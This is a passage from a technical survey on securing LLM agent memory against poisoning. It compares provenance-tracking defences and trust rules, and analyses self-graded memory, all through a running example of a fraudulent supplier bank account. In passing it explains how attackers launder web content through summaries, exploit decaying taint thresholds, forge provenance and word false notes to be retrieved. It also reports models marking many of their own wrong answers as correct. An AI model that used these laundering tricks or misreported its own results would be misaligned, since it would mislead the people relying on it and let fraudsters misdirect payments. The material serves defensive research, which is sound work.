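Paraphrasing an item can change how a filter judges it if the filter relies on wording. Summarising can likewise change the result of a defence that relies on recorded links between items, if the summary can drop or reverse a link.

Louck proves three theorems about a model of an agent that writes, retrieves and acts:

- Any defence that decides from an item's content, or from a derivation link that laundering can alter, sometimes lets an untrusted item cause a consequential action. Storing the item, paraphrasing it and acting on it is enough.
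- If the system does not fix an item's origin when it is written, an untrusted item can again cause such an action.
- A defence is non-malleable and prevents all such actions if it ties authority to the recorded origin and raises it only when enough independent trusted parties agree or the user approves that particular action.

These results come from a model checker, a program that examines every state the model can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two independent parties. For the design in the third theorem, the checker found 3,270 reachable states, all of them safe. This check alone does not show whether the design would be safe with four slots.

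Louck therefore adds an inductive argument. The checker starts from every state that satisfies the safety condition, including states the system could never reach, and confirms that no single step breaks the condition. Since the system starts in a safe state, it stays safe however many steps it takes. Louck argues by hand that the result extends to more slots and sessions. Writing only fills an empty slot, paraphrasing changes fields that the authority check never reads, raising an item's level requires the trusted parties, and the safety condition guards every action. None of this depends on the number of slots or sessions, but there is still no full machine-checked proof for arbitrary sizes.

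The formal model also simplifies paraphrasing by treating it as a change to an existing item, which keeps its origin field. A real summary is a new item with an empty origin field, so the software must fill that field from its own record of what the language model read. The theorem guarantees safety only if the field is correct.

### Taking the lowest level among the inputs

The usual rule for filling it in is taint propagation, under which anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted. With several levels, an item derived from $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gets

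$$L(\text{new item}) = \min\{L(x_1), \dots, L(x_n)\}.$$

Suppose the agent summarises five items about the supplier:

1. The registry lists account A (trusted).
2. An employee said to pay on the first of the month (trusted).
3. An employee said deliveries go to the north warehouse (trusted).
4. The agent noted, from the company's delivery log, that the last three deliveries were on time (agent).
5. A web page gives account B (untrusted).

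The summary is untrusted, so it cannot cause a payment. It is untrusted even if it never mentions account B, because the page was in the model's context when it wrote the summary and could have led it to leave out account A. Without the page, the lowest level would be "agent", and in Louck's design the summary could inform an answer.

Averaging the labels would be much less safe. If untrusted, agent and trusted count as 0, 0.5 and 1, the five items average 0.7. Adding more trusted notes would bring the summary's score closer to 1, so the page's claim would gain trust just from being summarised alongside them.

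For tools, Louck applies the same rule to each call. The output takes the lowest trust level among the arguments and stored items used in the call. It counts as trusted only if the company has also put the tool on a list of authoritative sources. Otherwise, any page a browser fetched from a trusted address would count as trusted. The draft payment is untrusted because account B was one of the arguments.

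The rule can miss untrusted values that a tool has stored. If the agent asks the accounting software a week later for the supplier's latest draft, it passes only the supplier's name, which is trusted, so the result is labeled trusted even though it contains account B. To prevent this, the company would have to keep untrusted values out of the accounting software or have the software store their labels. The rule can also be too strict. If the agent copies the supplier's name from a web page to look it up in the registry, the registry's answer is labeled untrusted even though it is correct.

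Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) go further in *ClawMMU* and distrust the summariser as well. They count the model itself as an input with the lowest authority, since injected text can steer what it writes. Everything the model writes to memory therefore remains "Evidence", which the agent may read but not act on, until the owner approves it. This would be true even if the web page were removed from the five items. They have yet to implement the design, and frequent approvals could make it tiresome to use. But the permission errors that Cerruti and colleagues found give some support to its caution, since the models made those errors without any hostile text.

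The idea is about fifty years old. Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model ordered security labels and used the order to decide where information may flow. In 1977, Kenneth Biba described the low-water-mark policy, under which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted. Hu and colleagues identify this policy as the same inheritance rule. Agent memory adds a new difficulty because an unreliable model produces the derived data.

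### Three systems that carry the label

MemLineage, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) and MAP-Graph all record where derived items came from, but they use that record differently. Ouyang and Hou present MemLineage, *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* introduces PPMF, and Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) present MAP-Graph, which is graph-based.

| | MemLineage | PPMF | MAP-Graph |
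|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Signed items, their parents and a weight for each parent | Source, trust level, history of changes, risk labels | Graph of sources, agents, memories, claims and actions |
| Level of a derived item | Lowest among parents with enough weight | Lowest among the sources supporting each claim | Product of several factors, one of them the lowest source trust |
| Point of checking | Retrieval and sensitive tool calls | Tool calls | Retrieval and proposed actions |
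| Main result against poisoning | No success for three scripted attacks | No success in 96 AgentDojo-based attack cases | No success in 450 synthetic tasks |

MemLineage tries to avoid labelling a summary untrusted because of a page that hardly affected it. It gives each parent $p$ of an item $c$ a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1 for its influence and ignores parents at or below a threshold $\tau$. Ouyang and Hou number the levels from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so the least trusted parent has the largest number:

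$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p:\,w(p,c)>\tau} \text{trust}(p).$$

The simplest way to set the weights is to give every item the model read a weight of 1. Alternatively, a second language model can estimate each item's influence. If every link's weight in a chain is above the threshold, an untrusted label will always reach the end.

The threshold is also the system's weak point. In one scripted test, the estimated weight of each link was 30% lower than the last, falling from 0.90 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label lasts through four rounds of summarising and disappears in the fifth. The item then has no parent above the threshold, so the default rule makes it fully trusted. A web page summarised five times could therefore be trusted as much as a user's instruction. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this and offer stricter settings. Louck found that denying inconclusive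 cases by default stopped laundering through summaries but still let through 74% of attacks that used a trusted tool's reply. It also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

A two-session test of MemLineage shows most directly what recording an item's parents adds. In the first session, the agent summarises an outside vendor document, and in the second it retrieves only the summary. A system that checked only signatures trusted the summary because its signature was valid, and sent the attacker's email. MemLineage found the summary's outside parent and blocked the call. The numbers were small in tests with live models. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10, and neither did so with MemLineage. Speed is no real obstacle, since writing an item took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved items took about 0.7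 milliseconds.

PPMF assigns trust levels to individual claims instead of whole summaries. In the five-item summary, the payment date traces to an employee and account B to the web page. When the agent proposes a payment, the software looks for the stored items that support the payment's arguments, first by explicit identifiers and then by matching values such as account numbers. If several items match, it uses the level of the least trusted one. It then compares that level with the risk of the action. The published policy requires a recorded user confirmation for any purchase, so even a payment to account A, which came from the registry, would need one.

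*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* reports no unauthorised high-risk actions with PPMF, while all the confirmed legitimate ones in the main tests went through. Every legitimate test case came with a confirmation record and every attack lacked one, so these results show only that the gate works when its records are right. The tests that removed parts of the system are more informative. On one synthetic set, once an ordinary summary had dropped the signs of an outside source, attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time with or without a search for those signs. When the memory's wording kept the source but the system had no gate, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time. When the researchers removed 20% of the provenance data, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time.

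MAP-Graph uses a graded score. It ranks each item by its similarity to the query times a path-trust value,

$$\rho = S \cdot I \cdot F \cdot P \cdot V \cdot A,$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. $S$ is the lowest trust among the item's original sources. $I$ is a penalty for the kinds of problem in its ancestry, such as 0.25 for untrusted or poisoned content. $F$ falls with each transformation, $P$ is 1 if the agent may read the item and 0 otherwise, $V$ adds 5% for each highly trusted ancestor up to 20%, and $A$ is the writer's reliability, normally 0.95.

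Suppose the web page about account B has an invented source trust of 0.2. Then $S \cdot I$ is 0.05 for the five-item summary, and the other factors can raise this to at most 0.06. That is far below the 0.30 that MAP-Graph requires for an answer and the 0.85 it requires for a high-risk action. The bonus in $V$ is questionable because it rewards a summary for containing trusted items even if they don't support its claims, but it is too small to matter here. The software also blocks a high-risk action outright if any supporting item has an untrusted ancestor.

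Wang, Yan and colleagues tested the value of following ancestry by comparing MAP-Graph with a control system that had the same trust and permission data for each item but did not check the item's parents. Poisoned memories caused impermissible actions in 36.44% of tasks with the control and in none with MAP-Graph. Removing MAP-Graph's check before the action raised its rate to 34.89%. Removing only the graded score left the rate at zero, although other unsafe decisions became more common. The protection against poisoning therefore came from the ancestry record and the final check, not the graded score. Across all tasks, MAP-Graph chose the exact correct response, such as blocking or asking for verification, 72.70% of the time. The tests used simulated actions and cleared the memory after each task, so they did not examine whether labels survive across sessions.

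### When almost everything becomes untrusted

The main objection to taint propagation is that untrusted labels spread with every step and are never removed. An agent that reads the web every day could end up barred from acting on its own memory. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this label creep and measures it in simulated systems of different sizes and layouts. Changing the agents' tools or connections reduced the loss of usefulness, but no arrangement eliminated it, so the paper concludes that systems also need controlled ways to raise a label's trust level.

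How quickly an untrusted label spreads depends mostly on how much material shares one label. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes giving a whole session one label as sound but unusable, since one web excerpt makes everything the agent learned in it untrusted. Zhan and colleagues tested a similar method, giving every memory the least permissive label in its source conversation. Unauthorised actions fell from 50.3% to 5.1%, but only because the agent almost stopped acting, with legitimate tasks falling from 49.4% to 5.1%.

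Labels for individual memories worked much better. In a complete pipeline, Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the message that mainly supported each memory, and ordinary code assigned the label from that message's source. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while task success stayed at about 40%. Labels can also be finer, with one for each argument of a tool call. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate actions, including payments and emails, in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together. A rule covering the whole context blocked all 13. Checking each argument allowed nine and kept out every value the attacker supplied, sometimes by replacing it with one from a trusted source.

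Finer labels depend on tracing each claim correctly, and an attacker can try to interfere with that. The attacker might publish a web page that repeats the registry's entry almost word for word and changes only the account number, hoping the software will credit the registry. *AgentKernel* accepts this risk of missed taint, which labelling the whole session avoids. Even without an attack, the automatic labels in Zhan and colleagues' pipeline were too permissive for 0.6% of 4,453 memories, or about 27, and a single wrong label on a bank account can cause harm.

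Software can also try to identify which inputs influenced an output. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels a model's reply according to everything the model read, which its designers admit may be too conservative. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with NeuroTaint, which looks for influence in the meaning of the text. In 140 scenarios where no untrusted content reached the action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. But NeuroTaint was wrong in all 14 control cases involving several sources or overlapping topics, where FIDES raised nine false alarms. Several notes about one supplier closely resemble those cases. Louck points out that NeuroTaint is also an offline auditor, so it can find a bad payment afterwards but not stop it.

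A simpler solution is to write a separate summary for each trust level. For the supplier, the model would summarise the first four items in one call and the web page in another. The first summary would keep the "agent" level, and the software wouldn't have to estimate the page's influence on it because the page wasn't in the model's input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a similar technique that identifies the messages that influenced a reply and generates the reply again from those alone. Separate summaries require an extra model call, and neither would show that the two account numbers conflict. The agent could record the conflict in a third, untrusted note, which would be enough to prompt a call to the supplier.

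Merging needs the same separation. If the software merges a registry record with a web page that repeats it, the lowest-level rule makes the result untrusted. An attacker could then disable correct records by publishing copies of them. MAP-Graph avoids this by storing items with the same meaning separately, each with its own ancestry. To save space, a system could merge duplicates, but only within the same trust level.

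Summaries can also link to the original text, so that the agent can use them to find information without relying on them for the details. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) keeps the full history in pages of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) that nobody can alter, and each summary lists the pages that support it. An agent can also use the full history to repair errors. In experiments by Cerruti and colleagues, rebuilding a structured memory from the complete record after every three blocks of history reduced unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% on average, though the models read up to three times as much text. The repair did not always last. In a small procurement test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

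A link shows only where a claim came from, so each original page needs its own trust label. The supplier summary can then remain untrusted without stopping the payment, because the agent uses the summary to find the registry record and the payment software takes the account number from that record.

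## Does frequent retrieval make a memory more trustworthy?

The note about account B keeps its "untrusted" label, but the agent can still read it. Over the next few months, employees ask about the supplier's invoices, bank details and payment dates, and the selector retrieves the note fifty times. Many memory systems make a frequently retrieved note easier to retrieve again, and some also present it to the model as more certain.

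### How use strengthens an item

Many of these rules go back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found in the 1880s that people forget new material quickly at first and then more slowly, and that reviewing it slows the loss. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, turned this into an update rule for a companion chatbot:

$$R = e^{-t/S}.$$

$R$ is the item's retention, $t$ is the time since its last recall and $S$ is its strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to $S$ and resets $t$ to 0. If $t$ is in days, an item that the chatbot has never recalled has a retention of 0.007 after five days. An item with nine recalls has a retention of 0.61 five days after the last one. Zhong and colleagues call the model exploratory and highly simplified. They wanted it to make the chatbot's forgetting seem natural, not to identify true facts.

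Later systems use the same curve to decide what to delete. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) drops any item whose retention falls below a threshold, although its tests did not simulate the passage of time and so provide no evidence for the rule. Bhardwaj's later design, *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), keeps the curve but computes the strength from several quantities:

$$S = \max\bigl(S_{\min},\ \alpha\log(1+a) + \beta i + \gamma c + \delta e\bigr).$$

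Here $a$ is the number of times the agent has accessed the item, $i$ its importance, $c$ the number of confirmations and $e$ its emotional salience. Because of the logarithm, the first ten accesses add far more than ten accesses after the hundredth. A confirmation may be evidence that an item is true, but the formula adds it to the access count, so a high $S$ doesn't show whether anyone confirmed the item or the agent just kept reading it.

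*H-MEM* (Sun and Zeng, 2025) makes the update depend on the user's reaction. When the agent uses a memory in an answer, the memory's weight rises if the user approves, falls if the user objects, and follows the forgetting curve if the user doesn't react. A language model chooses the size of the change. The system then passes the weight to the answering model as a "Confidence Level", so a measure of salience becomes a statement of how much to believe the memory. On the long-conversation benchmark LoCoMo, H-MEM beat its rivals by an average of 14.98 points on F1, a measure of answer accuracy. However, the ablation tests removed the system's layered storage and retrieval, not the feedback rule, so they do not show whether the rule helped.

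In Lai (2026), *CAMeR*, an item does not even have to reach the model to gain weight. The system scores each item against the query, with 60% of the score from embedding similarity and 40% from shared keywords. It then updates the item's weight:

$$w \leftarrow \begin{cases}\min(1,\ 0.99\,w + 0.2) & \text{if the score exceeds } 0.25\\ 0.99\,w & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

After about 50 such matches, the weight starts to decay more slowly. The selector ranks items by weight times similarity. Suppose the note about account B starts with a weight of 0.5. Three matching queries raise it to the maximum of 1. A registry record that starts at 1 and matches none of the next 100 queries falls to 0.37. If a later request has a similarity of 0.8 to the note and 0.9 to the record, the note scores 0.80 and the record 0.33, so the selector ranks the note first.

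The measured benefit is small. On Lai's synthetic benchmark of 76 items and 100 rounds, items that matched at least one query had an average weight 0.039 higher than items that matched none. The difference was 0.024 when the system ignored keywords. Ranking by weight improved retrieval precision by 0.008. The rule also defines a match loosely. In Lai's own example, a memory of the user's pet python scores 0.31 for a question about Python programming libraries. Lai lists the memory as correctly suppressed, but 0.31 is above the stated threshold, so the published rule would strengthen it.

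Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, give credit only to items that seem to have contributed to an answer. For each retrieved item, the software calculates $\tau$, the share of the item's words that also appear in the answer, and updates the item's importance:

$$w \leftarrow \min(1,\ w + 0.3\,\tau\,d),$$

where $d$ is smaller for items lower in the ranking. Importance never falls in normal use. If the agent's answer repeats the whole note about account B and $d$ is one half, the note gains 0.15, whether or not the account is right. Seven such answers take it from zero to the maximum.

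This creates a lock-in, because only items the agent already retrieves can earn credit. MEMOIR counteracts it by adding a bonus of $0.05\sqrt{\log(1+t)/(1+n)}$, where $t$ is the number of queries so far and $n$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved the item. A higher retrieval count therefore lowers an item's score, and only the item's apparent contribution raises it.

Anand and colleagues measured what share of the items needed for an answer were among the top five retrieved. On LoCoMo, credit alone improved this by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Adding the bonus raised the gain to 1.13 points, and giving credit only for answers in which the model was confident raised it to 1.50. Credit based on the correct answers, which a deployed agent would not have, raised it to 1.84. The complete system beat plain similarity search by 11.92 points, so most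 of its advantage came from other parts, such as keyword matching. On questions that required several facts from different places, the gain from confident feedback was 7.17 points. These figures measure whether the agent finds the relevant items, not whether it tells true items from false ones. The researchers acknowledge that a confidently wrong model may strengthen irrelevant items.

### From use to truth

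Suppose the company puts the chance that account B is correct at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule shows how a retrieval should change those odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{retrieved})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{retrieved})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{false})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The selector compares the note's text with the query and the other items in the store, but it has no information about the supplier's bank. It is therefore as likely to retrieve a false note as a true one with the same wording, so the ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 20%.

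Retrieval is evidence that an item is true only if the selector retrieves true items more often than false ones. This could happen in a store where employees write careful notes with the supplier's full name and invoice terms, while errors tend to occur in hasty notes. If the selector retrieved 30% of the true items and 20% of the false ones for some kind of request, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 and the credence would rise to 27%.

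An attacker can push the ratio below 1 by wording a false note to match the requests employees are likely to make. If the selector retrieved 60% of the false items and still 30% of the true ones, the ratio would be 0.5 and the credence would fall to 11%, so frequent retrieval would be a mild warning sign. The trigger phrases in *AgentPoison* are an extreme case of this.

Fifty retrievals of a note may all happen because its wording matches a common request. Once the system has allowed for that match, another retrieval adds no information about the account, so fifty retrievals do not justify fifty updates. If each retrieval multiplied the odds by 1.5, fifty would multiply them by more than 600 million, enough to make almost any claim look certain.

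Some designs put certain items in the context regardless of the query. In a *MemoryDojo* test, Yang and colleagues traced an instruction from an email that the agent had saved in the first session. The memory framework, Letta, kept the instruction in a "core" block that is always visible to the model, and before session 20 this block was still first in the list of memories supplied. Everything in such a block appears every time, whether or not it is trustworthy, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

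### Keeping an item because the agent will need it

A retrieval count is much better at predicting whether the agent will need an item again than whether the item is accurate. If employees asked about this supplier every week in spring, they will probably ask again in summer, so keeping the items that match those questions is a good use of limited space. Web browsers keep copies of recently visited pages for the same reason, whether or not the pages are accurate.

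Retrieval count is an incomplete guide even to which memories to keep, because a memory's value depends on both how likely the agent is to need it and how much harm its absence would cause. The company pays this supplier only twice a year, but a large payment could go to the wrong account if the registry record were lost. A note about the supplier's opening hours may be worth less, even if it is useful every week.

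Experiments on forgetting support this concern. Anand and colleagues tried three ways of restraining credit: letting it fade with age, withholding it until an item had repeatedly qualified for it, and limiting the number of credited items. Each had little effect on overall recall but cut recall by 4.6 to 5.9 points on questions that needed several facts, because it suppressed facts that the agent rarely used. Deletion was worse. Another model reviewed deletions made under two pruning rules and judged that 84% of 174 under one rule and 64% of 404 under the other had lost information. MEMOIR therefore merges items only after several checks and archives the originals.

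The forgetting rate also has to suit how often the memory is used. In Lai's 100-round test, a version of the SuperLocalMemory curve reduced the average weight to 0.036. Items that had matched queries ended up with lower weights than items that never had, partly because of when each had entered the store. A low weight may therefore reflect when an item was stored more than how useful it is, so archiving a rare but important item is safer than deleting it.

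### When surviving use is evidence

The best argument for counting uses of a memory is that each use exposes it to correction. If the company paid ten invoices into account B and the account was wrong, the supplier would soon ask for its money. Ten payments without a complaint are therefore evidence that the account is right.

Let $d$ be the chance that using a false item leads to a correction that reaches the memory system. If the uses are independent and nobody "corrects" a true item, surviving $n$ uses has a likelihood ratio of

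$$\frac{1}{(1-d)^n}.$$

With $d = 0.3$, ten uses without a correction raise a credence of 20% to 90%. With $d = 0.01$, even fifty uses raise it only to 29%, and with $d = 0$ they leave it at 20%. A retrieval counter records $n$ but contains no information about $d$.

This explains an apparent contradiction in memnode's *The Trust Hierarchy*, a vendor's description of its memory product. The article says that "recall frequency is not evidence of truth" but also counts repeated successful recall towards accepting an item as established. The two are compatible if "successful" means something checked the result. In the article's example, the agent runs a script from the remembered location and sees it finish, which is a reasonable test of whether the script is there.

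Using a memory tests it only if someone or something observes an outcome. Most of the fifty retrievals of the note about account B don't meet this condition. For example, when the agent reads the note while answering a question about delivery dates, nothing happens that could reveal a wrong account number.

The outcome must also result from using the item. If the payment software took account A from the registry, the supplier's receipt supports the registry record but not the note about account B, even if that note was in the model's context at the time. A counter that credits every item in the context would increase trust in both.

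Finally, the check must be independent of the item. An email confirming the payment is not independent if it comes from the fraudster who owns account B and runs the web page. The agent's own view that the task went well is not independent either, because the agent formed it with the note in its context. User approval is sometimes independent, but an employee who writes "thanks" when the agent schedules a payment has probably not checked the account number.

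Even real successes may not apply to the next task. *MemForm* (2026) tests agents on fabricated records of success and on histories in which every record counts as authentic but the successes are distributed across contexts in a way that favours a particular action. According to the benchmark's description, those successes do not establish that the same action is right in the new context. For example, ten correct payments to account B for spare parts would be little evidence of where to pay for the supplier's leasing business, which may be a separate company.

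### The Echo Gap

Agents that grade their own work do not meet the independence condition. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such an agent stores each task with its answer and a score, then later uses past tasks as examples.

For a stored episode $i$, let $r_i$ be the agent's grade and $U_i$ the correct grade, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The inflation is $b_i = r_i - U_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of times the agent reuses the episode. The Echo Gap exists when

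$$E[b_i \mid U_i = 0] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(b_i, n_i \mid U_i = 0) > 0.$$

Agents grade wrong episodes too highly and tend to reuse the most overrated ones most. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. In one set of 300 stored answers, the agent had marked 144 as correct, but only 15 of those were actually correct. The link between overrating and reuse is less surprising when the selector ranks episodes by grade, because a higher grade then directly causes more retrieval.

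Inflation can make the agent read a wrong episode more often (the retrieval channel) and rely on it more each time (the trust channel). Asadolahi and colleagues define an episode's influence as the product $\pi(i)\,\tau(Q_i)$, where $\pi(i)$ is the chance of retrieving the episode, $Q_i$ is its stored score and $\tau(Q_i)$ is how much the agent relies on an episode with that score.

Suppose a store holds 90 correct episodes scored 1 and ten wrong ones. The selector picks each episode with a probability proportional to $e^{Q_i/T}$, where $Q_i$ is the episode's score and $T = 0.5$. If the wrong episodes are correctly scored 0, they account for 1.5% of retrievals. If the agent scores them 0.8 instead, their share rises to 6.9%, or 4.7 times as much. If the agent also relies three times as much on an episode scored 0.8 as on one scored 0, the wrong episodes have about 14 times as much total influence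 as they would if scored 0.

If the selector ignores scores and uses only similarity, the wrong episodes' share of retrievals stays the same, but their influence still triples. Their retrieval counts would look normal, so a system that monitored only the counts would miss the problem.

New answers based on wrong episodes then enter the store themselves. Let $p$ be the share of trusted episodes that are wrong. The agent's error rate is $e = e_0 + \kappa p$, where $e_0$ is the rate with a clean memory and $\kappa$ measures how much bad episodes increase it. If the agent accepts a share $\ell$ of its wrong answers and $s$ of its right ones, the store settles where

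$$p = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}.$$

The researchers measured these values on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries, and found $e_0 = 0.32$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$ and $s = 0.90$. Without the feedback from memory to new errors, the formula predicts that 28% of trusted episodes are wrong. With the feedback, it predicts 45%, close to the observed 42%. The values were measured in the same run as the 42%, so the match supports the explanation but does not test it on new data.

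### A checker with different errors

Another model can check the grades, but if it makes the same mistakes as the agent, it will approve the episodes that most need correcting. Let $V_i$ be the checker's score and $\nu_i = V_i - U_i$ its error. The error-independence condition requires $V$ to track the truth and $\nu$ to have little correlation with the inflation $b$.

Suppose the system moves every stored score a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the checker's score. Split the checker's error into a part that echoes the agent's, $\beta b$, and an unrelated part, $\eta$. The variance of the inflation after the correction, written $b'$, is then

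$$\mathrm{Var}(b') = \bigl(1-\alpha(1-\beta)\bigr)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta).$$

If $\beta = 1$, the first term stays at $\mathrm{Var}(b)$ and the correction only adds noise. If $\beta = 0$ and the checker has no other errors, a full correction removes all the variance. Asadolahi and colleagues call independence a necessary condition, which is a little too strong, because by their formula any checker with $\beta$ below 1 can reduce the variance if $\alpha$ is small enough.

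Several checkers were tested on answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. Before any correction, the stored scores correlated with the truth at 0.22.

| Checker | Correlation of its errors with the agent's inflation | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Change in the stored scores' correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, answering again | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
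| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| A checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

Using a larger model or adding judges made little difference, because the judges shared many of the agent's blind spots. When all three GPT-5.4 models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Looking up outside evidence helped far more. For account B, this suggests that calling the supplier would be more useful than asking several models that have read the same web page.

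The other items in the store are not an independent check either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied agents that add their answers to a store and later retrieve them, so retrieved errors can produce new copies. In runs that started with mostly false records, the store usually ended up either mostly true or almost entirely false. When most records began false and the researchers admitted only answers consistent with the existing records, about 99% of the records ended up false with every model they tested. Marking where records came from helped only when the marks correlated with whether the records were true. These results assume random retrieval, and ranking records by similarity changed the outcomes considerably.

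On BIRD, Asadolahi and colleagues looked for independent signals that require no answer key. Their method, LUCID, lowers an episode's score from 1 to 0 if any of these conditions holds:

- the query fails, times out or gives different results in identical runs;
- the query returns nothing although the question expects an answer;
- the query filters on a name or similar value that is not in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another episode.

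Of the episodes LUCID flagged, 90% were wrong, compared with 46% of all episodes. It missed many wrong episodes, but demoting the ones it flags can still help if the share of correct flags exceeds $h/(g+h)$, where $g$ is the gain from demoting a wrong episode and $h$ is the loss from demoting a right one. This threshold is one half when the gain and loss are equal.

The agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with LUCID, averaged over two runs with the questions in different orders. LUCID beat self-graded memory by 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, and both differences were statistically significant. LUCID needed no extra model calls. Self-graded memory still did better than no memory, so the inflated grades reduced the benefit of remembering without eliminating it.

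### Forgetting by usefulness

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, tested what happens when an attacker plants items in a store that keeps whatever seems useful. Their system, CURATOR, is for agents on devices with little memory, such as robots. It gives each item $m$ a score for net value per byte:

$$\rho(m) = \frac{\hat V(m) - \lambda \hat H(m)}{b(m)}.$$

Here $b$ is the item's size and $\lambda$ sets the weight of possible harm. The value $\hat V$ is the product of the chance of retrieval, the item's estimated helpfulness and how much the system has compressed it. The harm $\hat H$ has one term for overly specific items from unrelated tasks and another for doubtful provenance. The system fills the available space in order of score and tries to condense an item before dropping it.

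CURATOR estimates an item's helpfulness without an answer key, by checking whether the item makes the model's sampled answers agree more. A false note can increase agreement just as a true one can. If the note leads the model to name account B in every sampled answer, the note looks helpful.

In the attack tests, judging memories by usefulness alone did little to protect the store. With four planted items, attacks succeeded 75% of the time, whether the system kept everything or dropped the least recently used items, which cut the store from 287 to 107 kilobytes. When CURATOR ignored harm, attacks succeeded 79% of the time, and when its score left out the provenance term, the rate stayed near 80% with two to fifteen planted items. With the provenance term, no attack succeeded. Removing this term barely changed task accuracy or store size, so neither measure would have revealed the danger.

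However, the term combines an item's origin with how much its wording resembles an injected instruction and how often the item has reinforced itself across sessions. Wu and colleagues explain that the system admits legitimate items from other agents, which have the same outside origin as planted ones, because their other two scores are low. The result therefore does not show that checking origin alone stops attacks, or that the system would catch a plain false sentence such as "supplier's payments go to account B". When attackers forged the origin of fifteen planted items so that they seemed to come from the agent itself, up to 30% of attacks succeeded.

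The paper is also unclear about repeated use. Its introduction describes suspect items as "unreinforced", but its later explanation treats a high self-reinforcement count as a sign of risk. The later explanation makes more sense for items that the agent itself keeps rewriting, since an attacker could benefit from that rewriting.

### What a retrieval counter may change

A retrieval counter may change an item's salience. It can help determine which of several relevant items the agent reads first, and how long the store keeps an item before archiving it, as long as rare but important records are protected separately. In a graph store, it may also strengthen links between items that the agent retrieves together, to guide what the agent reads. It can also help determine which items to check first, because an error in a frequently used item can do more damage.

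An item's retrieval count should not change its credence, its authority or the trust level set by its channel, and the software should not show the count to the model as "confidence". The system should record tested outcomes separately. An outcome may change an item's credence only if the result was observed, the result depended on that item, and the check was independent of both the item and the agent's own grade. The item still needs whatever approval or trusted source an action requires before it can authorize that action.

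After fifty retrievals, the agent should therefore be no more willing to pay into account B than it was on the first day. But the retrievals do show that employees keep asking about the supplier's payments, which is a good reason for someone in accounts to call the supplier this week.

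## Repeated claims and independent sources

Retrieving one note fifty times gives the agent no new evidence, but storing several records of the same claim may. Suppose that by autumn the purchasing agent has also saved account B from a trade directory, a price-comparison site, a reseller's help page and a newsletter. Whether the five records it now has are much better evidence than one depends on how each publisher learned the account number.

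For independent reports $E_1, \dots, E_n$, Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood ratios:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(E_i\mid\text{true})}{P(E_i\mid\text{false})}.$$

Reports are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the claim is true, one report makes another neither more nor less likely. Suppose the company's credence in account B starts at 20%, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the account is right as if it is wrong. One report raises the credence to 43%, and three independent reports raise it to 87%. But if the directory and the reseller copied the web page, they would have printed its number whether or not it was right, so given the page, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 43%.

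A copy can add a little evidence if the copier checks the claim first. For example, a directory editor who calls the supplier before reprinting the number might catch a mistake.

### Finding copiers by their mistakes

Database researchers faced this problem when they combined conflicting data from many websites. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) describes a circular problem in which copying is easier to detect if you know which values are false, but finding the false values requires knowing which sources copied which. Its method estimates the true values, the accuracy of each source and the dependence between sources in turn, over several rounds.

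Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, work this out in detail. Suppose source $S$ is right with probability $A$, and each question has $n$ equally likely wrong answers. The source gives any particular wrong answer with probability $(1-A)/n$, so the log of the likelihood ratio for its vote is

$$A'(S) = \log\frac{nA}{1-A}.$$

The confidence in a value $v$ is the sum over the sources that give it,

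$$C(v) = \sum_{S} A'(S)\,I(S),$$

where $I(S)$ is the probability that $S$ did not copy the value from a source already counted. A certain copy therefore adds nothing.

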